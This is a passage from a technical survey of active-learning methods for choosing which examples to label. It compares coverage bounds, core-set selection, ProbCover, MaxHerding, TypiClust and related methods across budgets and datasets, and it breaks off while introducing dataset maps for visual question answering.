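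R(S) × L × C / Δ

and it can be below L only if R(S) is less than Δ/C. With ten classes, the covering radius must be less than a tenth of the smallest distance between two classes.

Removing C from the radius version raises the threshold to Δ, but this does not help much. Once the radius is below Δ, each pool example is nearer to some chosen example than to any example of another class, so a nearest-neighbour classifier already labels the whole pool correctly. The mean-distance version needs D(S) below Δ, which is easier to achieve because a few outliers hardly affect the mean.

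In the pool of 100 points from the first section, Δ is 4. The pair (0, 4), which classifies every point correctly, has a radius of 20 and a mean distance of 0.26. With L = 1 and the λ_ℓ term left out, the original bound gives 20 × 2/4 = 10, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. The mean-distance bound gives 0.26/4 = 0.065.

### Measurements on real and artificial pools

Equilbey measured these quantities on three pools: 600 points from two overlapping Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters, 1,297 small images of handwritten digits, and 2,000 images from MNIST. The MNIST pool had eight versions, each with a different embedding. Four used no labels, including raw pixels and pixel vectors scaled to equal length. The other four came from networks trained on 100 to 20,000 labelled images outside the pool.

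| Pool and embedding | Δ | Δ/C | Smallest distance between two images | Share of pool that greedy k-center labels before the radius is below Δ | Share that greedy k-medoids labels before the mean distance is below Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.22 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 53.9% | 6.9% |
| MNIST, raw pixels | 3.78 | 0.38 | 1.45 | 89.5% | 27.8% |
| MNIST, scaled pixels | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 88.8% | 20.8% |
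| MNIST, network trained on 20,000 labels | 4.04 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 88.0% | 27.7% |

On every image pool, Δ/C was smaller than the distance between the two closest images, so the radius can fall below Δ/C only if every image in the pool is labeled. Even without dividing by C, getting the radius below Δ with greedy k-center required labeling about nine-tenths of the MNIST pool.

The table's last column uses greedy k-medoids, which is the same as the greedy Facility-Location algorithm in the previous section. At each step it adds the example that most reduces the mean distance D(S), whereas k-center aims to reduce the largest distance.

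To compare the methods, Equilbey started from 20 random images, added between 8 and 128 more by random selection, greedy k-center or greedy k-medoids, and trained a logistic regression classifier on the embeddings. Equilbey repeated each comparison 50 times. The original bound was above 10 in every run on the image pools, which made it uninformative because the loss could not exceed 1. The mean-distance bound was also uninformative in all of these runs, partly because λ_ℓ was large for the trained classifiers.

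The tightest bound in the analysis replaces λ_η with what Equilbey calls the impurity, the share of the pool whose nearest chosen example belongs to another class. On raw MNIST pixels with 128 added images, greedy k-center left a difference of 0.32 between the pool loss and the weighted loss on the chosen images. The impurity was close to this difference, at 0.30, but the λ_ℓ term added another 3.67 to the bound. Calculating the impurity also requires the labels of the whole pool, so it cannot guide the choice of what to label.

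Even a bound too loose to be informative can rank subsets in the right order. Equilbey tested this by checking how often the subset with the smaller radius also had the smaller gap. The two rankings agreed on the digits pool at larger budgets, but on the Gaussian pool and on raw MNIST pixels, the subset with the smaller radius usually had the larger gap. Greedy k-center achieved the smallest radius, as intended. On MNIST, however, its mean distance from an image to the nearest labelled one was larger than that of random selection, because it used labels on isolated images and left the rest of the pool farther from a labelled one.

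Greedy k-center had mixed results on classifier accuracy. With 128 added images, it beat random selection by 1.3 percentage points on digits, but on MNIST it was worse than random selection under all four embeddings made without labels. Greedy k-medoids beat random selection on both image pools under every embedding. With 128 added images and the original pixels as the embedding, it did so by 3 to 4.5 points. On the Gaussian pool, where the classes overlap, greedy k-medoids was 0.7 points worse than random selection.

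Equilbey also trained a small neural network from scratch in each of five rounds and used its hidden layer as the embedding, as Sener and Savarese had done with a larger network. Greedy k-center now beat random selection at every budget on MNIST, and its lead on digits grew to 2.5 points. The choice of embedding may therefore explain some of the disagreement in the literature, and core-set selection may work better when distances come from the model being trained.

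These pools were small, no subset had more than 148 labels, and the classifiers were simple. Equilbey notes that deep networks trained on larger pools may behave differently. The size of the starting sets may also explain why k-medoids did well here, although the similar k-medians did poorly for Sener and Savarese. Sener and Savarese had 1,000 labelled images before selection began, enough to cover the dense regions, whereas Equilbey had 20.

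### ProbCover: balls of a fixed size

Core-set selection covers every example with the smallest radius the labeling budget allows. ProbCover, a method by Yehuda and colleagues, instead fixes the radius and covers as many examples as the budget allows. A stray image then remains uncovered unless labeling it adds at least as much coverage as labeling any other image.

Their justification is a different bound, for a nearest-neighbour classifier. Draw a ball of radius δ around every example. The coverage is the probability that a new example falls inside the ball of a chosen one. The purity is the probability that a new example's own ball contains only examples of its class. Then

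error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

The proof shows that every example the classifier gets wrong is counted by one of the two terms. If the example lies outside the covered region, the first term counts it. If it lies inside, its nearest chosen example is within δ and belongs to another class, so the ball around the misclassified example is not pure and the second term counts it.

In the 100-point pool, balls of radius 1 around 0 and 4 cover 98 points. Every ball of that size is pure, so the bound on the error is 2%, and the true error is zero. Covering all 100 points with two balls requires a radius of 6, with centres at −20 and 4. At that radius only the balls around the two outliers are pure, so the bound rises to 98%. The true error with these centres is 49%.

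The algorithm counts, for each example, how many uncovered examples lie within δ. It chooses the example with the highest count, marks every example within δ of it as covered, and repeats. It has the same 63% guarantee as the greedy algorithm for Facility-Location. It can run on large pools because it stores only the pairs of examples that are closer than δ. In ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, each image had 24 such neighbours on average. Finding the pairs took about 10 minutes on one graphics processor, and choosing 1,000 images took 15 minutes on a CPU.

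δ is hard to choose because a larger ball covers more but is less pure, and purity depends on labels that nobody has yet. Yehuda and colleagues divided the pool into as many clusters as there are classes, treated each cluster as a class, and took the largest δ at which 95% of the balls were pure. The embedding came from a network trained on the unlabelled images (self-supervised learning).

They tested ProbCover on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version with 200 classes) and ImageNet, labelling about one image per class in each of five rounds. It outperformed random selection, core-set selection and the other methods they tried. In a direct comparison with core-set selection on CIFAR-10, ProbCover was better when choosing the first 100 images. When adding 1,000 images to 1,000 already labelled, only ProbCover clearly beat random selection. When adding 5,000 to 5,000, core-set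 selection beat random selection and ProbCover was the weakest. This fits the bound, because with thousands of labels, small, pure balls can cover all the data.

### MaxHerding: a gradual edge

Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, found that ProbCover's accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on δ and that the 95% rule often chose a poor value. They attribute this to the ball's sharp edge, which makes two examples 0.99δ apart count as equivalent and two examples 1.01δ apart count as unrelated.

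Their method, MaxHerding, replaces the ball with a similarity that fades gradually,

k(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y)² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly it fades. The generalised coverage of a subset is the average, over the pool, of each example's similarity to its nearest chosen example. This is the Facility-Location function with a particular similarity, divided by the size of the pool, so the same greedy algorithm and guarantee apply. ProbCover is the special case in which similarity is 1 inside the ball and 0 outside. For the smooth version, the researchers proved a similar bound on the nearest-neighbour classifier's error. It replaces the impurity term with the average similarity between an example and the nearest example of another class.

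ProbCover and MaxHerding choose differently from an artificial pool with 80% of its points in one cluster and 20% in another. Both first choose a point near the middle of the larger cluster. ProbCover then chooses another point in the same cluster, just outside the first ball, because many points there remain uncovered. MaxHerding chooses its second point in the middle of the smaller cluster, because it counts the points just outside ProbCover's ball as already partly covered by the first.

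Changing σ had little effect on MaxHerding's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the researchers kept it at 1 throughout. Four formulas for the similarity also gave nearly the same results. With a nearest-neighbour classifier and a few labels per class, MaxHerding did better than the other methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. ProbCover was best on Tiny ImageNet but well behind on the two CIFAR datasets, which the researchers attribute to the rule for choosing δ. The original code for that rule was not public, so they wrote their own, which one of ProbCover's authors confirmed was correct. Optimising the same coverage by k-medoids was only slightly more accurate than using the greedy algorithm and took more than ten times as long.

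Core-set selection generally beat random selection on unbalanced versions of the datasets, in which the rarest class had 2% as many images as the most common one. It had not done so on the balanced versions. ProbCover's accuracy on the unbalanced CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet sometimes fell as it received more labels. MaxHerding still did best overall, ahead of core-set selection.

Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, report results for a wider range of budgets. The table shows the average difference in accuracy from random selection, in percentage points.

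| Method and budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | DomainNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core-set selection, low | −2.7 | −4.5 | −1.4 | −3.5 | −6.6 |
| MaxHerding, low | +5.0 | +4.1 | +2.1 | +6.2 | +10.6 |
| Core-set selection, high | −10 | −9.6 | −5.5 | −2.7 | −12 |
| MaxHerding, high | +0.1 | −2.2 | −1.5 | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| Uncertainty Herding, high | +3.0 | +2.1 | +0.8 | +2.3 | +2.0 |

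Core-set selection was worse than random selection on every dataset at both budgets. The high-budget results contradict those of Yehuda and colleagues, who found that core-set selection beat random selection on CIFAR-10 with thousands of labels. At that budget, they measured distances in the classifier's own embedding, so the embedding may again explain the difference, but neither study tested this.

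MaxHerding's advantage disappears at high budgets because the method doesn't account for what the classifier has already learned. Uncertainty Herding multiplies each pool example's contribution to the coverage by the classifier's uncertainty about it, so covering an example that the classifier is already confident about adds little. It also sets σ to the smallest distance between two labelled examples, so σ shrinks as labels accumulate. Yehuda and colleagues had similarly found that smaller balls worked better at larger budgets.

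### The choice of radius and distance

Another option is to give each chosen example its own radius. *DCoM* (Mishal and Weinshall, 2024) starts with ProbCover's δ and adjusts it for each example once the labels arrive. The current classifier predicts a class for every unlabelled example, and the method looks for the largest ball around each newly labelled example in which enough of the predictions match its label. Examples deep inside a class can therefore get larger balls than examples near a boundary. Mishal and Weinshall also proved a version of the ProbCover bound with separate radii, but in practice the size of the balls depends on how accurate the classifier's predictions are.

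All these methods depend on how distance is measured as well as on the radius. When Yehuda and colleagues applied ProbCover to raw pixels instead of the self-supervised embedding, accuracy dropped considerably. Two photographs of the same dog against different backgrounds may be far apart in pixel space, so a ball around one may not contain the other.

*Fermat ProbCover* (Bhusal, Do and colleagues, 2026) keeps ProbCover's algorithm but changes the distance. A route between two examples steps from one pool example to another, and each step of length a adds aᵖ to the route's total. The Fermat distance is the smallest total over all routes. With p = 1, a straight jump gives the smallest total, which is the ordinary distance. With p = 3, one jump of length 2 adds 8, but ten steps of 0.2 add only 0.08 altogether. Two examples are therefore close if a chain of other examples links them, and far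 apart if every route crosses an empty region.

They illustrate this with 600 points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. An ordinary ball around a point at the tip of one crescent reaches across the gap into the other. A Fermat ball around the same point stretches along its own crescent and contains more points, nearly all of the same class. Fermat distance therefore eases the conflict between coverage and purity.

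The Fermat version was the best method on most of the eight datasets tested, which included handwritten digits and satellite images. Six of the datasets used raw measurements rather than embeddings, and all the tests used a nearest-neighbour classifier. The researchers tuned the radius separately for each dataset, which is harder to do when labels are scarce.

The main exception was COIL-20, which has 1,440 photographs of 20 objects on a turntable. Margin sampling, which labels the images where the classifier's two most likely classes are nearly tied, did better than every coverage method. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that the objects form such well-separated clusters that exploring the pool soon stops being useful. But margin sampling also started with one labelled image of every object, while the coverage methods started with none, which may explain part of its lead.

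## Choosing the first ten images to label: typical against atypical examples

ProbCover and MaxHerding did well with a few labels per class, a budget at which most active-learning methods do no better than random selection. Researchers call this failure the cold-start problem. They usually attribute it to the classifier's probabilities, which many of these methods use to measure uncertainty about each unlabelled image. A neural network trained on only ten labelled images tends to memorise them, and its probabilities for other images are unreliable.

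Hacohen and colleagues argued instead that, with a very small budget, a classifier learns most from typical images, and that the unusual images uncertainty sampling selects become useful only later. If so, better estimates of uncertainty would not solve the problem.

An earlier experiment also suggested that the choice of labelled images affects accuracy. *FixMatch* (2020) introduced a form of semi-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The network predicts the class of an unlabelled image and, if it is at least 95% confident, trains on a heavily distorted copy with the prediction as the label. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with four randomly drawn sets of ten labelled images, one from each class, and trained four networks on each set. Accuracy ranged from 48.58% to 85.32%, with a median of 64.28%. Networks trained on the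 same ten images gave similar results (between 61% and 67% for one set, and between 68% and 75% for another), so much of the variation came from which images had labels.

The researchers then sorted the CIFAR-10 training images from most to least representative of their class, divided the order into eight groups, and drew each set of ten images, one per class, from a single group. Sets from the most representative group gave a median accuracy of 78%, and sets from the middle gave 65%. With ten outliers, the network stayed at 10%, the accuracy of guessing. The ordering came from models trained on all the labels, so it cannot be used to choose which images to label. Each set also contained every class, which a method without labels cannot guarantee.

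### How TypiClust chooses

TypiClust, the method of Hacohen and colleagues, looks for typical images without using any labels. In each round it adds B images to the L that already have labels:

1. Train a network on the whole pool without labels and use its next-to-last layer as the embedding. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar embeddings to two distorted copies of the same image.
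2. Divide the pool into L + B clusters. The labelled images can occupy at most L of them, so at least B clusters contain no label.
3. Take the B largest clusters without a label, and from each one choose the image with the highest typicality.

Typicality is the density score T(x) from the first section, with K = 20 neighbours. Other values of K gave similar results. For the second step, the researchers used either k-means or SCAN, a neural clustering method. They capped the number of clusters, at 500 for the two CIFAR datasets, and ignored clusters of fewer than five images. Once every usable cluster has a label, the method returns to the clusters with the fewest labels, starting with the largest.

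None of these steps needs a trained classifier, so TypiClust can choose the first batch. With a budget of ten, it finds ten clusters and selects the image in the densest part of each for labeling.

### Separating typicality from diversity

TypiClust uses clusters to make the chosen images differ from one another and a density rule to make them typical. To find out whether both matter, Hacohen and colleagues compared it on CIFAR-10 with three variants. One picks a random image from each cluster, another picks the least typical image from each cluster, and the third ignores the clusters and picks the most typical images in the whole pool.

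The pool of 100 points from the first section has 49 points at 0, 49 at 4, and outliers at −20 and 10. With a budget of two, k-means puts the points at −20 and 0 in one cluster and those at 4 and 10 in the other.

| Rule | Diverse | Typical | Points chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical in each cluster (TypiClust) | Yes | Yes | 0 and 4 | 100% |
| Random in each cluster | Yes | Not by design | Usually 0 and 4 | 98% on average |
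| Least typical in each cluster | Yes | No | −20 and 10 | 51% |
| Most typical, no clusters | No | Yes | Any two of the 98 points at 0 and 4 | 50% or 100% |

On CIFAR-10, TypiClust did better than all three variants. The rule without clusters did poorly because the most typical images lie close together in the embedding and often look like copies of one another. This result supports the familiar argument for diversity.

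The other two variants test whether diversity is enough. They use the same embedding and clusters as TypiClust and also take one image from each cluster, so their choices are spread over the pool in the same way. They differ only in which image they take. Choosing the least typical image from each cluster gives a set with no redundancy but made up entirely of unusual images, much like the outliers that core-set selection picks at small budgets.

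Choosing images at random within clusters also did much worse than TypiClust, so the embedding and the clusters cannot explain the whole gain. In the 100-point pool, random choice loses only two percentage points, because only two of the points are outliers. The larger loss on CIFAR-10 suggests that poor examples of a cluster are much more common among real images.

Hacohen and colleagues ran this comparison on one dataset and at small budgets, and they plotted the results without printing the accuracies, so it is hard to say which ingredient contributes more. Typicality may also help indirectly. TypiClust chose sets that matched the pool's class proportions better than those of the other active-learning methods, and part of its advantage could come from missing fewer classes.

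TypiClust chooses its own first batch, while its competitors start from a random one. This difference doesn't fully explain its advantage, because TypiClust still did best when the researchers gave every method the same random start. Its lead was larger, though, when it also chose the first batch. Yehuda and colleagues repeated this check for ProbCover and TypiClust and found the same.

### Ten labels and 93.2% accuracy

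In the TypiClust paper's best-known result, Hacohen and colleagues chose ten CIFAR-10 images, labelled them, and trained a network with FlexMatch, a semi-supervised successor to FixMatch that also uses the unlabelled images. Accuracy averaged 93.2% over three runs, which they describe as "an improvement of 39.4% over random selection".

Random selection reached 53.8% if the 39.4% means percentage points, or 66.9% if it is a relative improvement. The first reading is more likely, at least if the random draw ignored classes. Ten images drawn at random from ten equally sized classes cover only about 6.5 classes on average. A classifier cannot predict a class that has no labelled examples, so average accuracy could not be much above 65%.

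Missing classes could therefore explain much of the gap. To control for this, the researchers also compared TypiClust with a random draw that had the same number of images from each class. TypiClust still won by a large margin with ten labels on CIFAR-10, 300 on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 on Tiny ImageNet. The other active-learning methods did not improve on random selection in these tests.

*Unsupervised Selective Labeling*, which proposes a separate method for choosing images without labels, gives figures for both steps.

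| Images to label | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.9% | 34.3% |
| Random, balanced by class | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Chosen by the method | 93.5% | 48.6% |

On CIFAR-10, balancing the classes added 5.7 points and the choice of images added another 4.9. On ImageNet, they added 6.8 and 7.5 points. Class balance therefore accounts for about half of the total gain, and the method achieved the other half without knowing any classes in advance.

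The gains are much smaller when a network learns from the labelled images alone. With 200 labels on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 34.1% accuracy after TypiClust and 31.8% after random selection, both too low to be of much use. The network that reached 93.2% learned mostly from the unlabelled images, and the ten labels mainly name groups that it can already tell apart. A typical image works well for this because it is likely to be in the middle of its group.

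### Accurate uncertainty did not help

If unreliable probabilities were the only cause of the cold-start problem, a method with accurate probabilities should do well from the start. Hacohen and colleagues tested this with an "oracle", a network trained on all the labels of CIFAR-10. For each image they calculated the oracle's margin, the difference between its two highest class probabilities. A small margin means the image is ambiguous even to a network trained on every label.

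They then started new networks from ten labelled images and added ten more in each round, choosing those with either the smallest or the largest margins, and averaged the results over 100 networks. Selecting uncertain images by the oracle's margin gave poor accuracy, even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling. The researchers suggest ordinary uncertainty sampling does less harm because its estimates are so noisy that it behaves partly like random selection. The same oracle margin worked well when thousands of labels were available.

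The test rules out one explanation for the cold-start problem, but the oracle is an imperfect stand-in for accurate uncertainty because it identifies the images that remain ambiguous after 50,000 labels. A network trained on ten labels has high uncertainty on almost every image, and the image that would improve it most could be one that the oracle classifies with high confidence.

### A model with an easy and a hard region

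Hacohen and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which the best examples change as the budget grows. A share p of the data belongs to an easy region and the remaining 1 − p to a hard one, and a separate classifier learns each region. After m examples, the error in the easy region is E(m). In the hard region it is E(αm), where α is a difficulty factor. With α = 0.1, ten hard examples reduce the hard region's error by as much as one easy example reduces the easy region's. If m₁ labels go to the easy region and m₂ to the hard one,

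total error = p E(m₁) + (1 − p) E(αm₂)

Random selection gives m₁ = pm and m₂ = (1 − p)m on average. Suppose that a small number of labels Δ moves from the hard region to the easy one. The total error changes by about

Δ × [p E′(pm) − α(1 − p) E′(α(1 − p)m)]

where E′ is the slope of the error curve. Slopes are negative because more examples reduce the error. The move helps if the bracket is negative, which means that

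p |E′(pm)| > α(1 − p) |E′(α(1 − p)m)|

The left side is the benefit of labeling one more easy example, and the right side is the same for a hard example. Each benefit is the region's share of the data multiplied by how fast its error is falling.

The researchers' example uses E(m) = e^(−m), p = 0.8 and α = 0.1. The condition becomes

0.8 e^(−0.8m) > 0.02 e^(−0.02m)

Dividing both sides by 0.02 e^(−0.8m) gives 40 > e^(0.78m), so

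m < ln 40 / 0.78 ≈ 4.7

With fewer than about 4.7 examples, oversampling the easy region reduces the error. With more, it increases the error, and oversampling the hard region is better. The first label in the easy region reduces the error 40 times as much as the first in the hard region, but the easy region's error falls so quickly that more labels there soon help little.

Setting the two benefits equal gives the best split for any budget, m₁ = (ln 40 + 0.1m) / 1.1, unless this exceeds the whole budget.

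| Budget | Error with random selection | Best split (easy, hard) | Error with best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.4% | 2, 0 | 30.8% |
| 4.7 | 20.0% | 3.8, 0.9 | 20.0% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 4.3, 5.7 | 12.4% |
| 20 | 13.4% | 5.2, 14.8 | 5.0% |

With fewer than about 3.7 examples, the best split puts none in the hard region. With 20, random selection puts 16 in the easy region, where five would be enough, and its error is nearly three times the lowest possible.

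### What the model assumes

The result depends on several simplifications:

- The regions are independent, so a label in one teaches nothing about the other. A neural network shares what it learns across all images.
- Both regions have the same error curve, stretched by α, and the error falls towards zero. Wrong labels or truly ambiguous images would prevent this.
- The easy region must satisfy α < p/(1 − p). If it is too small, the order reverses and the hard region should come first.

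The condition on α also gives "easy" an unusual meaning. With p = 0.8, any α below 4 is allowed, so a region could need fewer examples than the other and still count as the hard one because it holds so little of the data. The total error a label removes, which is what matters at the start, depends on a region's size as well as its difficulty.

The shape of the error curve matters less. Hacohen and colleagues proved that the preference switches if the error eventually falls faster than any power of m and some technical conditions hold. They also proved an exponential bound on the error of linear classifiers when a clear gap separates the classes, and they found that the errors of VGG-16 networks on groups of CIFAR-100 classes stayed below an exponential curve. But a slower decline can also produce the switch. With E(m) = 1/(1 + m) and the same p and α, it happens at about 7.9 examples.

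The model does not include images, so the researchers needed a further argument to connect the easy region with typical examples. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier and assumed that any two images closer than some distance ρ have the same class, so each labelled image determines the class of everything within ρ of it. If these small neighbourhoods do not overlap, the share of images they cover is roughly the sum of the densities at the labelled points multiplied by the volume of a neighbourhood. The error is lowest when the labelled images lie in dense places and far enough apart to avoid overlap, and TypiClust is designed to select such images.

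This argument is close to the one behind ProbCover. It justifies choosing examples from dense regions only while there are few labels, and it does not prove that later examples should come from sparse regions. We also can't use the model to find when to switch on a real dataset, because p and α are unknown and the figure of 4.7 examples comes from an invented curve.

### Testing the switch by removing labels

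Hacohen and Weinshall (2023), in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited*, tried to locate the switch from the data. Their method, SelectAL, measures which kind of example matters most among the images that already have labels:

1. Choose about 5% of the labelled images with TypiClust, remove them, and train a network on the rest.
2. Do the same with inverse TypiClust, which picks the least typical image in each cluster, and with a random choice.
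3. Compare the networks' accuracy on images held out from training. The lowest accuracy shows which kind of image the classifier can least afford to lose.
4. Label more of that kind. If removing typical images did the most damage, use a low-budget method such as ProbCover. If removing atypical images did, use a high-budget method such as BADGE, which combines uncertainty with diversity. Otherwise choose at random.

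The test cannot use a method that looks at the labels. When Hacohen and Weinshall used BADGE to choose which images to remove, accuracy fell less than with random removal at every budget. They suggest that an image loses its value to a classifier that has already learned from it.

Inverse TypiClust also directly tests the theory. On CIFAR-10 it beat random selection at high budgets, although it did not match the best high-budget methods. Its selection rule worked poorly for the first few dozen labels but became useful later, with the same embedding and clustering.

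Other methods followed the same pattern. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks, averaged over ten runs, as the total number of labels increases.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 200 | CIFAR-10, 8,000 | CIFAR-10, 30,000 | CIFAR-100, 200 | CIFAR-100, 10,000 | CIFAR-100, 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.8% | 76.0% | 87.2% | 5.3% | 39.9% | 60.7% |
| TypiClust | 34.1% | 75.7% | 87.1% | 7.1% | 39.7% | 60.4% |
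| ProbCover | 35.1% | 76.1% | 87.1% | 8.2% | 40.0% | 61.4% |
| Core-set selection | 29.4% | 75.8% | 87.7% | 5.6% | 39.1% | 61.4% |
| BADGE | 31.3% | 76.5% | 88.1% | 5.3% | 39.5% | 61.9% |

At 200 labels, TypiClust and ProbCover led random selection by two to three points. At 8,000 to 10,000 labels, no method in the table was more than half a point ahead of random selection. At the largest budgets, BADGE led random selection by about one point, and TypiClust had fallen slightly behind random selection. Choosing the wrong kind of example did little harm by then, because each new batch was only a fraction of the labelled set.

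SelectAL matched the best method, or came within the margin of error, at each of these budgets, and in every experiment it moved from the low-budget method to random selection and then to the high-budget method. But Bae and colleagues could not reproduce this. Their attempts gave "extremely inconsistent and unreliable estimates" of the right regime and much lower accuracy than the published results. They had to write their own code because none was public, and they found that small implementation decisions changed the result. The method also needs many training runs, and some labels must be set aside for testing even though labels are scarce when the budget is low.

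Bae and colleagues also objected to a sharp switch, since there is often no clear boundary between low and high budgets. Their method, Uncertainty Herding, moves gradually from representative to uncertain images. It does this partly through a temperature, a number that divides the classifier's raw scores before they become probabilities. The method sets the temperature so that the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy on a few held-out labels. A poor classifier gets a high temperature, which makes its uncertainty almost the same for every image, so the method selects mainly by coverage. As the classifier improves, the temperature falls and differences in uncertainty begin to affect the selection. With a fixed temperature and radius, the method did worse than MaxHerding at low budgets and worse than margin sampling at high ones.

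### Three phases of labelling

Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, divide the process into three phases instead of two. They start from an upper bound on a classifier's error on new examples. The bound is the sum of four terms: the classifier's error on the labelled images, the mismatch between the labelled images and the pool, the classifier's complexity, and a term that shrinks as more images are labelled. They argue that different terms are largest at different stages of labelling, and that the best method at each stage is the one that reduces the largest term.

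Only the last term is easy to calculate for a deep network, so the researchers tracked substitutes. They estimated the mismatch from the difference in class proportions and the mean distance from a reference image to its nearest labelled image, which is essentially D(S). They estimated coverage from the mean distance between each labelled image and its nearest labelled neighbour, which actually measures diversity.

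On CIFAR-100, with networks trained from scratch, the phases were:

- Up to about 5,000 labels, representativeness mattered most. TypiClust had the smallest mismatch with the pool and led in accuracy by about 2%.
- From about 5,000 to 25,000 labels, coverage mattered most. Core-set selection began to overtake TypiClust, which kept adding similar images from dense regions.
- Beyond about 30,000 labels, uncertainty mattered most. Entropy sampling (a form of uncertainty sampling), BADGE and Uncertainty Herding reached the highest accuracies.

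To place the boundaries more systematically, the researchers fitted a line with two breaks to the measurements for each dataset.

| Dataset and training | First break | Second break |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 5,000 labels | 8,300 labels |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 6,700 labels | 37,900 labels |
| CIFAR-100, fixed SimCLR embedding | 700 labels | 11,000 labels |
| ISIC, photographs of skin lesions | 7,000 labels | 10,000 labels |

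A budget that is high for one dataset can therefore be low for another. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images, but the second break came at a budget more than four times as large on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. Starting from a SimCLR embedding moved both breaks to much smaller budgets, though the classifier in that setting was only a single layer trained on top of the fixed embedding, and its simplicity may also have contributed.

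The number of phases is less certain than the overall trend. Machnio and colleagues compared fits with one to five segments using a standard score that penalises extra segments, and the score kept improving up to five on every dataset. They chose three because the fit was close and easier to interpret. The middle phase also has the weakest support in other work. In Hacohen and Weinshall's table, core-set selection did worse than both random selection and TypiClust at 10,000 labels on CIFAR-100, which is within the range where Machnio and colleagues found coverage most useful.

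They also tested a combined method that switches from TypiClust to core-set selection and then to uncertainty sampling at the fitted breaks. It did better than the single methods, but the breaks came from completed labelling runs, so nobody could have known them in advance. In their tests, Uncertainty Herding was the worst method on CIFAR-10 when labels arrived ten at a time, although Bae and colleagues had found it the best at low budgets.

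In the experiments of *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026), TypiClust ran out of clusters to choose from after several rounds on CIFAR-100 and two other datasets and stopped before using its full labeling budget. The procedure that Hacohen and colleagues describe avoids this by returning to clusters that already have labels, so the failure may come from a difference in implementation. Machnio and colleagues also found that TypiClust was slower in larger rounds, taking 2.5 minutes for a round of ten labels on CIFAR-10 and 16.8 minutes for a round of 1,000.

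TypiClust's early advantage depends on the embedding, though studies differ on how much. Hacohen and Weinshall tested it on Tiny ImageNet with four self-supervised embeddings and found similar accuracy with all of them, but lower accuracy with an embedding from a simple network trained to reconstruct pixels. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, Machnio and colleagues found that TypiClust passed 50% accuracy with MoCo v3 embeddings but barely beat random selection at the same budget with BYOL embeddings. Both are self-supervised, so typicality may be a much better guide to useful examples in one self-supervised embedding than in another.

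## Questions about images: when the unusual examples cannot be learned

Inverse TypiClust beat random selection at high budgets, which suggests that atypical photographs are worth labelling once a classifier has learned the ordinary ones. But some datasets contain unusual examples that a model fails to learn however many labels it gets. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (*Mind Your Outliers!*, 2021) found many such examples in visual question answering, where a model receives a picture and a question about it. They concluded that selection methods fail to beat random selection because the methods waste labels on these examples.

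### The experiment

The researchers treated question answering as classification. The model picks its answer from a fixed list, and each answer on the list is a class.

| Dataset | Questions in the pool | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-Food | 4,000 | 20 |
| VQA-Sports | 5,000 | 20 |
| VQA-2 | 400,000 | 3,130 |
| GQA | 900,000 | 1,842 |

People wrote the questions in VQA-2, while those in GQA are synthetic. VQA-Sports and VQA-Food are small subsets of VQA-2 in which every answer is one of 20 common sports or foods. The researchers made them to check whether the large number of possible answers was the problem, since earlier work on active learning had mostly used tasks with few classes.

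They trained five models. Two were logistic regression classifiers with different image features, and LSTM-CNN was an early neural network for the task. BUTD, which won a 2017 competition on visual question answering, gives more weight to the objects in the picture that matter for the question. LXMERT is a larger network already trained on pairs of images and text. Its public version had been trained on questions from these datasets, so they obtained a version that had not.

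The study compared eight selection methods, including random selection. Four used the model's predictions: least confidence, entropy, entropy averaged over ten runs with random parts of the network switched off, and BALD, which selects questions on which those runs disagree. The other three were versions of core-set selection, which labels the examples farthest from any labelled one. These versions measured distance in the embedding of the question, the image, or the two combined.

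Each run started with 5% to 50% of the pool labelled, then added another 10% of the pool and retrained the model in each round.

Core-set selection was slow, taking about 20 GPU-hours for one round on VQA-2. For the large datasets, the researchers compressed the embeddings and updated the distances only once for every 2,000 questions chosen. Between updates, choosing a question does not make its near-duplicates any less likely to be chosen, so this version loses some of the diversity the method is meant to provide. It was still too slow for some of the runs on GQA and with LXMERT, so they left those runs out.

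None of the seven methods reliably beat random selection. On VQA-Sports, starting from 500 labels, least confidence did slightly better than random selection with LSTM-CNN. All the methods did about as well as random selection with BUTD and worse with LXMERT. On VQA-Food, least confidence with LSTM-CNN was again the only exception. LSTM-CNN's results also varied the most between training runs. On VQA-2, the methods did relatively better when they started with half the pool than with a tenth, but they still did not beat random selection. On GQA, they did about as well as random selection or slightly worse.

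Going from 200,000 labelled questions in VQA-2 to all 400,000 raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Every method started with the same 200,000 questions and ended with all 400,000, so none had much room to outperform the others. Starting with 200,000 questions is therefore a weak test of selection, and starting with 40,000 is a better one.

### Dataset maps

To find out why the extra questions helped so little, the researchers used dataset maps, a tool that Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dataset Cartography*. A model trains on the data for E passes. After each pass e, the method records p_e, the probability that the model gives to an example's correct label. Each example then has two coordinates:

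confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

variability = the standard deviation of p₁, p₂, …, p_E

Three invented examples, each followed for five passes, show the main regions of the map.

| Probability of the correct answer after each pass | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
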